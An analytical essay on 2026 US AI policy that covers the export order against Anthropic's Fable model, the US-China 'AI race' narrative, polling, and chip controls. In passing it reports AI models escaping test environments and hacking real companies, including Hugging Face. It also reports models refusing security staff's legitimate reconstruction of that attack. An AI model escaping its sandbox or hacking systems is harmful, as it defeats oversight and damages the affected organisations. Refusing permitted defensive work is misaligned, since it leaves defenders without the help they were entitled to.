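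In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another office in the department. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

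The same committee had approved the chip bills. Its top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Huizenga, who sponsored the Chip Security Act, pressed Kessler about a request from four committee chairmen to act on chipmaking equipment and undersea cables.

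BIS, the agency that hawks and safety groups wanted to strengthen against China, wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But by then it had not added anyone to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign firms, since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It had, however, shut down an American model.

### What safety groups said about it

ARI had been asking for stronger export controls for two years, but it did not welcome this one. MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*, quotes Carson as saying that the government "must have the capacity to evaluate and even block" advanced models in extraordinary situations. He thought it should do so consistently, under clear rules and without political favoritism. In his view, this decision did not meet that standard. His position is sensible and very close to that of Anthropic, which said the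 government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Carson also warned that the order "risks America's edge in AI innovation". That is an odd point for a safety group to stress when the government has just acted on a possible danger from an AI model, since an opponent of any testing law could say the same. But he also said that ad hoc decisions could let dangerous technology through.

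Others worried that the government had punished the wrong company. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, argued that the government had singled out Anthropic after the company accepted unusually strict limits on Fable and drew attention to the model's hacking skills. If developers conclude that candor about risks leads to a shutdown, they will be less candid, which is bad for any kind of oversight. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, so it was reasonable to suspect a grudge, though the evidence for one is circumstantial.

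*On Fable and Export Controls*, by security researchers at AI Village, objected that the order had taken a tool away from people who were using it to protect real systems. It asked for a more transparent process with input from the security field.

William Reinsch, who once held a job like Kessler's, was gloomier. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argued that overly loose controls let enemies obtain dangerous technology, while overly tight ones push foreign buyers toward other suppliers and deprive American companies of money they need for research. He did not believe a technical fix would settle the matter, since no such fix lasts. He advised trying to advance faster than China instead of trying to slow it down.

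### Was this oversight?

In one sense, the alliance clearly did. The government decided that a model was too risky and forced its developer to withdraw it, which is more than any American law on AI testing has done. The withdrawal may also affect what other developers do. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". A developer that remembers June 2026 will probably share its next model with the government, even though the executive order makes sharing voluntary.

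But a threat is a poor substitute for a duty, because a developer that wants to comply can't look up what it must do, and one with good connections may not have to do it. The dominance act is a useful comparison because it would also have let the Commerce Department stop a model.

| | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Dominance act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Two models from one company | Every developer whose model meets the definition |
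| When the government acts | After release | Before release, within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice |
| Standard | None published | A set evaluation and rubric, with the rubric sent to Congress |
| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | Explanation owed to the developer |
| Appeal | Negotiate or sue | Second review, or appeal to the commerce secretary, each within 90 days |

The most serious difference is the lack of a standard. Hoefer points out that the government already had people who could test models, but it had never published which results would lead to which restrictions. He describes two possible rules. The government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defense, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, is a good one under the first rule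 but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the second rule has some merit because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

The dominance act was closer to the second rule. It measured a model against what a person could do without any frontier model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Fable might well have had trouble meeting that standard, but Anthropic would have known the test in advance and could have fixed the problem before hundreds of millions of people had access.

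The Fable episode exposes weaknesses in the act. The act mostly covered decisions before release and included little about a flaw discovered afterwards, which is what officials thought they had here. Opening a review was optional, so an administration could skip it for a company it favored. A developer's appeal would have gone to the commerce secretary, whose department sent Anthropic its letter.

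## Did safety groups strengthen the story of an AI race?

Safety groups may have made the story of an AI race more convincing, but they did not invent it. By 2018, five years before ARI was founded, technology executives were telling Congress that regulation would help China overtake America in AI. Senators expect a defense contractor to talk up a foreign threat, and may listen more closely when the same claim comes from people who think AI could be a catastrophe for everyone.

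### Who built the race narrative

The fullest history of the AI race narrative comes from people close to the AI safety movement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote the paper *When the Chips are Down* with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author. A later article in Transformer draws on the paper to trace the narrative from 2017 onward through congressional testimony, newspaper ads, industry white papers and companies' submissions to the government. These sources show who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but they can't show how many lawmakers believed it.

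In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American defense circles noticed at once, and the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded this was a sales pitch.

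Other companies had commercial interests too. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive took out a full-page newspaper ad telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

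When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in the submissions from Google, which wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic, which warned that China was trying to build powerful systems with military uses. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

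The article spreads the blame beyond companies, saying that Eric Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy also appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder and also supports the journalism center where the article's author works. Hashim, one of the paper's authors, edits Transformer. They disclosed the funding and included the foundation in the story, so there is no obvious sign that its money protected it, although the headline blames Silicon Valley. The article doesn't mention ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or any other group that lobbied on the chip bills.

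Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a stronger claim elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the story of China racing to superintelligence was almost entirely "constructed and promoted" by US-associated actors. He is probably right about who has told the story most often in Washington, though that doesn't settle whether China is racing.

People can mean different things by an AI race. Most of the companies claimed that if America slowed down, it would lose customers, military strength and influence, as it might in any important industry. Some people in the Biden administration believed more specifically that whoever built artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would gain an irreversible advantage. According to Transformer, "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular ideas in policy circles after ChatGPT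 came out. People worried about AI risk had discussed these ideas for years. If the safety movement contributed anything original to the race narrative, it was probably the belief that whoever finished first would keep the lead permanently.

### How it became an argument against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". The hearing was about Facebook's handling of user data, so the warning was also a way to draw attention away from the company's conduct.

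Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, made the same argument in 2024. On stopsb1047.com, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, they warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and asked Californians to contact their assembly members. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his veto doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him.

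The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made the argument easier to believe. David Sacks said it proved that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order. Within days, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The leaders on AI policy in both parties were now using Cold War language without needing safety groups to suggest it.

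Ted Cruz applied the argument to federal law when he announced a Senate hearing in May 2025. He said America should beat China by "outracing" it in innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws ran ads saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". Congress still removed the ban, so the race argument doesn't always succeed, even with a lot of money behind it.

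In May 2026, the story of an AI race briefly stopped a measure that would have required almost nothing of developers. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with the heads of AI companies attending. The order would have created a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release, partly because officials feared what systems like Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer security, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony.

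Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) both reported the remark. He gave the lead over China as his public reason for postponing the order, though he also said he didn't like certain aspects of it and may have had other objections.

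Trump signed an order with a voluntary framework twelve days later, so the delay had little effect. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), the White House had called in the largest American developers by August to review the details, after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real companies during tests. The delay is still the clearest case of a president using the race to refuse oversight. If even a voluntary framework could be seen as a threat to the American lead, a binding one would be much harder to adopt.

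### Is it a race?

Arbel and Tokson, law professors at Alabama and Utah, argue that AI development is not like a race because it has no finish line. America won the space race by landing on the moon, but AI developers will go on adding capabilities indefinitely. A country that is ahead for a year has won nothing permanent unless it uses that year to conquer or disable its rival. The professors say that officials who have this in mind should say so openly.

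They also think that a leader that speeds up may help its rivals speed up too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model.

This is a good argument against rushing to build models, but a much weaker one against chip controls. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads, including those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because rivals can't easily copy the factories, capital and know-how behind them. They also accept that a lasting American lead might come from chips, data centers and electricity. So a safety group could have rejected the race narrative and still campaigned for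 chip controls.

The professors' argument is less certain when it comes to AI that improves itself. They recognize that a system able to build its own successor might turn a small lead into a permanent one, but they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and power. Aschenbrenner and many others who fear AI expect the opposite. Someone who agrees with him has reason to think the race has an end, but also to fear reaching it, since nobody knows how to control the AI that would exist by then.

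The rival in the AI race may not be Chinese. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

### What safety groups could have added

Safety groups could have strengthened the story of an AI race by making it more credible, by repeating its premises to lawmakers, or by letting every policy be judged on whether it would help the United States beat China.

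People who studied AI risk had an early warning about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of this narrative as well as those of an actual race. They were concerned that the narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also asked what researchers should do in response.

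The evidence that safety groups made the race story more credible is strongest for the Biden years. Officials had no reason to fear losing a race to AGI unless they thought it was possible. Researchers and funders who took AGI seriously because they thought it was dangerous helped make the idea respectable in Washington. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the result as a winner-takes-all mindset that has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks, in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Dario Amodei, who was known for caution, warned that China could surpass America "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner's fears also sounded disinterested at first, but shortly after publishing them he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

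But this evidence is about a foundation, some think tanks, a company and a former OpenAI researcher. The groups that lobbied on the chip bills came later, and by 2025 they were talking to an administration that largely rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks measured victory by how widely the world used American technology. When these officials used the race to argue against regulation, they meant a race for market share, and they disagreed with ARI about the policy that supposedly followed from it.

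Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, came closest to using the safety movement's own ideas. When he ordered the military to adopt AI widely, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Hegseth used the safety field's term to dismiss its concern, which isn't evidence that safety groups persuaded him there was a race.

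The groups clearly repeated the premises of the race story, in ARI's press releases and in the joint letter of June 2026. It is much harder to show that this changed anything. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that "AI nationalism" was already a shared assumption there. The term refers to the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Altman testified at one of those hearings in May 2023, before ARI existed. No lawmaker seems to have said publicly that a safety group convinced them that there was an AI race.

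Repeating the race story might still matter, as an Axios conference in September 2025 shows. Amodei told the audience that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, Cruz argued that beating China had to come before regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei wanted a lead over China partly so that developers could be careful without falling behind, but a listener who had just heard how much depended on staying ahead might reasonably have found Cruz more persuasive.

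There is some evidence that safety policies also came to be judged by whether they would help America win the race. The Center for AI Policy presented its proposed checks on developers as security audits, and Brad Carson objected to the order against Anthropic partly because of its effect on America's lead. A group that judges a government decision by its effect on that lead has accepted the standard Trump used when he postponed the May order. But Carson also asked for clear rules, so he didn't treat the lead as the only consideration.

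### Does talk of China reduce support for AI rules?

If hearing about China makes people less willing to regulate AI, a safety group that talks about China may be undermining its own cause. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closest to measuring this effect. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it. At first, 66% preferred limiting it and 19% preferred allowing it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, those figures were 50% and 33%.

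That is a large change, but the pollsters asked the same people twice. Some may have changed their answer because the questions in between made it obvious what the survey was about. A proper experiment would have asked a separate group the second question without mentioning China. The published summary also gives no sample size. Even after the warning, respondents still favored limits by 17 points.

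*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, describes a randomized experiment with less dramatic results. Some respondents read an article saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read an article that quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third article gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

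The nationalist article barely changed anyone's views. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%, while the one quoting Hawking had little effect. This is mildly encouraging for people who prefer warning about a race to promising to win it, although the effect of one message out of three could be due to chance. But GovAI had told everyone, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people react when they first hear of a race. GovAI also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, but not about rules for developers.

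Other pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported on an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Many voters therefore seem to want both safety and the lead, but most choose safety if they can't have both.

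The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that favors AI regulation, tested whether security language increases support for federal oversight of AI. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters about oversight in eight ways (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). All eight versions won easily, but the version proposing national security testing did worst. The table compares it with safety testing and export controls.

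| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Government national security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | not given | 61% | 72% |

In this poll, 72% of Republicans supported safety testing and 65% supported national security testing. The comparison is rough because the questions also differed in other ways and the Republican figures come from only about 339 people. Still, the poll does not support the idea that safety groups must talk about national security before Republican voters will accept testing. Republican members of Congress may be different, since they also have to consider the White House and donors.

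Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using focus groups whose participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they heard. Conservatives were more worried than liberals about China getting chips. But the case for guardrails that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

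The race premise has public support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who know more about AI care more about American leadership in it. But *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology in a poll for a coalition of artists' groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8% think it has done too much. Even American Compass, ARI's partner in the chip campaign, found that the people it classed as China hawks preferred closer economic cooperation with China to further separation, by 55% to 24%.

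None of these studies isolates the effect of safety groups. To measure it, a researcher would have to show people the same claim about a race with China, attribute it at random to a safety group, a chip company or a senator, and then ask for their views on rules for American developers. Ideally the respondents would be congressional staff, because voters mostly support AI rules already but Congress hasn't passed them.

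### The defense of the groups

The groups have a strong defense on timing and money. The race narrative was at least six years old when ARI began its public work. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, started with more than 400 times as much money as ARI spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), based on reporting by Wired, describes a campaign by a nonprofit linked to the network to spread favorable messages about AI and fear of China. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in making American fears look manufactured, but the original reporting was American.

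Lawmakers also hear about the race directly from the industry. In March 2026, Silicon Valley executives met members of Congress at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington, where House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the keynote. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) described China as what united the two. Politicians would probably have used the word "race" about as often since 2024 even if every safety group had avoided it.

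Silence would also have had a downside, because lawmakers would have heard about China anyway, possibly only from people who opposed regulation. A group that says America can win safely at least gives a worried senator a reason to support both an American lead and some rules. Voters seem to like this position. In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, reported in TIME, 50% wanted America to use its lead to enforce safety limits and 23% wanted it to race China.

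This defense is weak because the groups rarely said "win safely" when they campaigned on chips. In its public statements on the H20 and the GAIN AI Act, ARI talked about winning and left out safety. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, came closer in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), where he said that powerful AI needs safeguards and "cannot fall into the wrong hands". With that sentence, he might appeal to a China hawk while still asking for rules at home and without promising victory. ARI could have included a similar sentence in every chip letter it signed.

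### Would safety rules lose the race?

In his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepted the premise of an AI race for the sake of argument and asked how much safety rules would slow America down. He had in mind laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks, report problems and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

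Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. Alexander guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work at company salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% instead. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location verification for chips. With that 2% total, America's compute advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

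Alexander compared this with chip smuggling and chip sales to China, which could erase most of America's advantage in new compute, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. Sacks opposed safety rules on the grounds that they might help China, yet he supported the chip sales. Alexander concluded, convincingly, that such people weren't really basing their positions on the race with China.

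He also thought safety rules might help America compete. Developers who secure their models against escape also make them harder for spies to steal, and tracking where chips go would reduce smuggling. Passing a modest law now could keep lawmakers from passing one in a panic after a disaster. And if America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who wanted to do the same might find it easier to act.

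The American lead in models has turned out much shorter than Alexander assumed. He equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By December 2026, the best open Chinese model was 93 days behind on one index. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) also put the gap between open models and the frontier at a matter of months.

Converting his costs into days shows whether this changes his conclusion. If each tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost sets a developer back by log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of that time. At Alexander's one to two years per tenfold increase, that is three to six days. The other rows show a cost of 10%, which he mentions in case his estimate is ten times too low, and ten such costs added together.

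| Extra cost of training | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8x | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1x | 15–30 days |
| 100% | 5.0x | 110–220 days |

A loss of three to six days is small even with a lead of 93 days, so his argument holds for the laws he had in mind. A 10% cost would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead, and doubling the cost of training would erase it. These figures are pessimistic, because if a tenfold advantage now gives a lead of only three months, a 2% cost sets a developer back by less than a day.

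The estimate is more sensitive to training cost, because testing costs about the same whether a model is cheap or expensive to train. For a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to train, Alexander's $25 million would be 2.5% of the training cost, not counting delays or paperwork. The relative burden would be greater for smaller developers, which is one reason such laws usually apply only to the largest.

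Cain gives an example of another drawback of safety measures that doesn't appear in a training budget. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security staff tried to use leading American models to reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff used a Chinese open model instead. No law required those safeguards, but a law might well lead developers to add more. Alexander had argued that China was most likely to win in applying AI, and that AI safety barely affects that area.

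Delay is a bigger problem for his argument than money. A 30-day government review before release, the maximum in Trump's voluntary framework, is about a third of a 93-day lead. The 90-day review in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would take nearly all of it. The real loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model during the review, and Chinese companies that learn from American releases would also have to wait. The delay also wouldn't accumulate, because each American model would arrive 90 days late no matter how many came before it. Still, a senator looking at a chart of public models would see the lead almost disappear.

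Alexander wrote that people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because they don't want dictators to have superintelligence. His argument is useful to a group defending a law that places little burden on AI companies. But it relies on that burden being small, and careful testing may sometimes require a long delay. With the lead at three months, the six months of safety work that Amodei imagined would leave America behind. A group that had told Congress for two years that America must stay ahead would find it hard to explain why the delay was worthwhile.

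## What did the alliance do to cooperation with China?

America could spend six months on safety without falling behind if China agreed to stop for six months too. Critics of chip controls say that the controls and their campaigners' hostile language make such an agreement harder to reach. They can point out that Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July 2026. Supporters of the controls can point out that it still agreed in September to talks with Washington about the risks of AI.

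### The charge

A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review argued that rules for advanced AI can't work worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write them, and that American policy was blocking progress toward such rules. The author had attended a closed meeting in Paris that February where China presented its new network of AI safety organizations. He feared that containing China by restricting its chip supply would end any chance of an international consensus.

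The essay also described how the rivalry could turn violent. Neither government can be sure how close the other's companies are to AGI, and either might attack data centers to stop the other from building it first. If Beijing thought American companies had almost reached AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler, made the same charge, writing that export controls are "poisoning the atmosphere for international cooperation on AI". This is the same enmity as in the race model, and it may also lead a rival to refuse to negotiate.

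Both critics base their arguments mainly on how governments are likely to react. This is a sensible start, but an example of a negotiation that broke down over chips would be much stronger evidence.

### Should anyone call chip controls AI safety?

Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, made a narrower complaint in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to Silicon Ranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian thinks Americans who equate export controls with AI safety set back AI safety in China and elsewhere. She described researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. She answered them with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

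Export controls help the United States by holding back China. A researcher who describes them as AI safety, which is supposed to benefit everyone, expects everyone to favor them. A Chinese colleague who hears that description may well suspect that testing and incident reporting are also meant to serve American interests.

The reply accepts most of this. It agrees that nobody should expect Chinese researchers to help with export controls, and says that controls always create winners and losers. But it argues that controls are still a safety measure, because the risk of a catastrophe for all humanity rises as more countries and companies have powerful AI, and chip controls keep that number down. People who agree that few should have powerful AI can still disagree about who should have it.

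The two writers are partly addressing different questions. The reply is about what the controls do, while Qian's complaint is about how the "safety" label affects the people who hear it. A policy could reduce risk even if it is a mistake to call it "safety" in front of the country it targets.

ARI mostly avoided the mistake Qian describes, though probably not for her reasons. It wrote about American leadership instead of safety in its statements on the chip bills, so a Chinese reader would have taken it for another group of China hawks. The word "safety" is more of a problem for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has it in its name.

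### Can different institutions contain China and work with it?

Qian's critic also argues that cooperation is still possible under the controls. He says the US government and RAND can work on controls while organizations such as METR and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, build relationships with Chinese developers. He concedes that the controls make this work somewhat harder.

Some cooperation continued after the first controls in October 2022. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled those AI developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The safety network China presented in Paris is its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment saw it as a sign that China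 was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that the organization held its own safety forum in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese premier opened.

Western speakers with hawkish views don't always lose a Chinese audience, either. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how an influential WeChat account covered Dario Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI. Amodei supports chip controls and treats the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat in the essay, but the account summarized it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant".

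This evidence supports the reply, but not strongly, because the commitments are voluntary and a friendly article on WeChat doesn't show what officials think. The separation is also less clear than the reply suggests. Anthropic campaigns for chip controls and would also like Chinese developers to copy its safety methods, so those developers would have to take advice from a company that is trying to keep chips from them.

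### Are chip controls like nuclear nonproliferation?

The reply compares chip controls with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It says the best policy is to keep other countries from getting the bomb while working with them on reactor safety and waste. It ranks keeping the bomb from them without that cooperation second, and relying on diplomacy alone last.

The comparison has some force, since governments did manage both at once. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain in which countries without the bomb promised not to build one, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. China never agreed to the chip controls and got nothing for them.

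The treaty was also meant to stop countries that didn't yet have the bomb from getting it. China already has models a few months behind the best American ones, and it makes chips. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee on China, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that domestic chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90%. Part of that change happened because Nvidia was no longer allowed to sell some of its chips there, but it still means that Washington can't cut off China's supply as it might cut off a country with no chip industry.

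The history of the treaty suggests cooperating with China, which is not the policy the reply defends. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty together during the Cold War because neither wanted anyone else to get the bomb. The closest equivalent for AI would be an American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous systems from third parties. A host at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the treaty might become a model for talks on AI safety in two or three years. Chan told the committee that terrorists or other states could combine American and Chinese models to get around each company's safeguards, which gives both governments a reason to cooperate.

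China may already be moving toward its own limits on AI models. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports in July 2026 that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on their models. Beijing may be worried about misuse, or it may just want to keep Chinese know-how at home.

Qian's critic conceded that he saw no clear safety reason to limit Chinese frontier models, since models at the time seemed far from dangerous. But by July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes break all the way into a simulated company network.

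He also suggested blocking chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent chips through the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The idea has merit because a rented chip stays in a data center, where its owner can watch how customers use it and cut them off. The Commerce Department did nearly the reverse in November 2026, when it restricted remote access while still allowing H200 sales case by case.

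### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

A government that isn't trying to build AGI would give up little by agreeing to limit it. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers have other goals. Their "AI Plus" Initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. The latest five-year plan, which began in 2026, prioritizes robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan compared this crash program for chips to the Manhattan Project.

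Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have larger ambitions and talk about achieving AGI. But Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company plans to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

Other specialists agree with Chan. Andrew Lohn warned a congressional commission on China against assuming that the Chinese share America's "fixation on being at the bleeding edge" (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia argues that talk of a race has hidden the real contest over how widely each country uses AI.

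Translation adds to the confusion. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy who had just returned from the Shanghai conference, told Hendrix (2025) in an interview for *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates back into English as "general purpose" AI. The term can mean a superintelligence or a chatbot that is useful for many tasks. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, makes the same point with the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai. ByteDance and other technology companies sent flowers when it opened, but that isn't evidence of a race.

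The House Select Committee disagrees. Its 2026 report on Chinese AI, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", refers in its subtitle to a Chinese campaign to acquire frontier capabilities. Chinese companies have tried hard to keep up with the best American models, and Kimi K3's third place on one index in July suggests that China is interested in the frontier.

Chan's view seems to fit the public evidence on what the Chinese government wants better. But he attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and money. The argument that the controls are unnecessary because China isn't racing therefore relies on how China behaves under those controls, and Beijing might choose differently if it had plenty of chips. DeepSeek could also build something dangerous without any order from Beijing, so whether the government is racing matters more for diplomacy than for the risk.

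### Does being behind make Beijing less worried?

Xi Jinping spoke at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, days after news broke that the three chip bills were in the Senate's defense package. He warned of AI risks including "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses, Rebecca Arcesati called this his first known mention of that danger in connection with AI. She wasn't sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity.

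Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, wrote that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, she wrote, Beijing pays more attention, partly because it wants to be taken seriously as a leader on AI. A year earlier in Shanghai, several people had told Webster they expected the Americans to run into the dangers first, because American models were further ahead.

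If Lu is right, chip controls that kept China two years behind would also have made AI risk seem less urgent in Beijing and made Beijing less interested in an agreement. That would complicate the safety case for the controls, and the race model leaves it out. Lu wasn't sure whether the change was sincere or would lead to action, and China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

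### How China responded to the controls and the rhetoric

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned the three bills in a statement that July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes him as saying that China would "firmly reject" putting negative content about China into the defense bill. He told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. He complained about supply chains and free trade, and the quoted passages contain no threat to withdraw from talks on AI.

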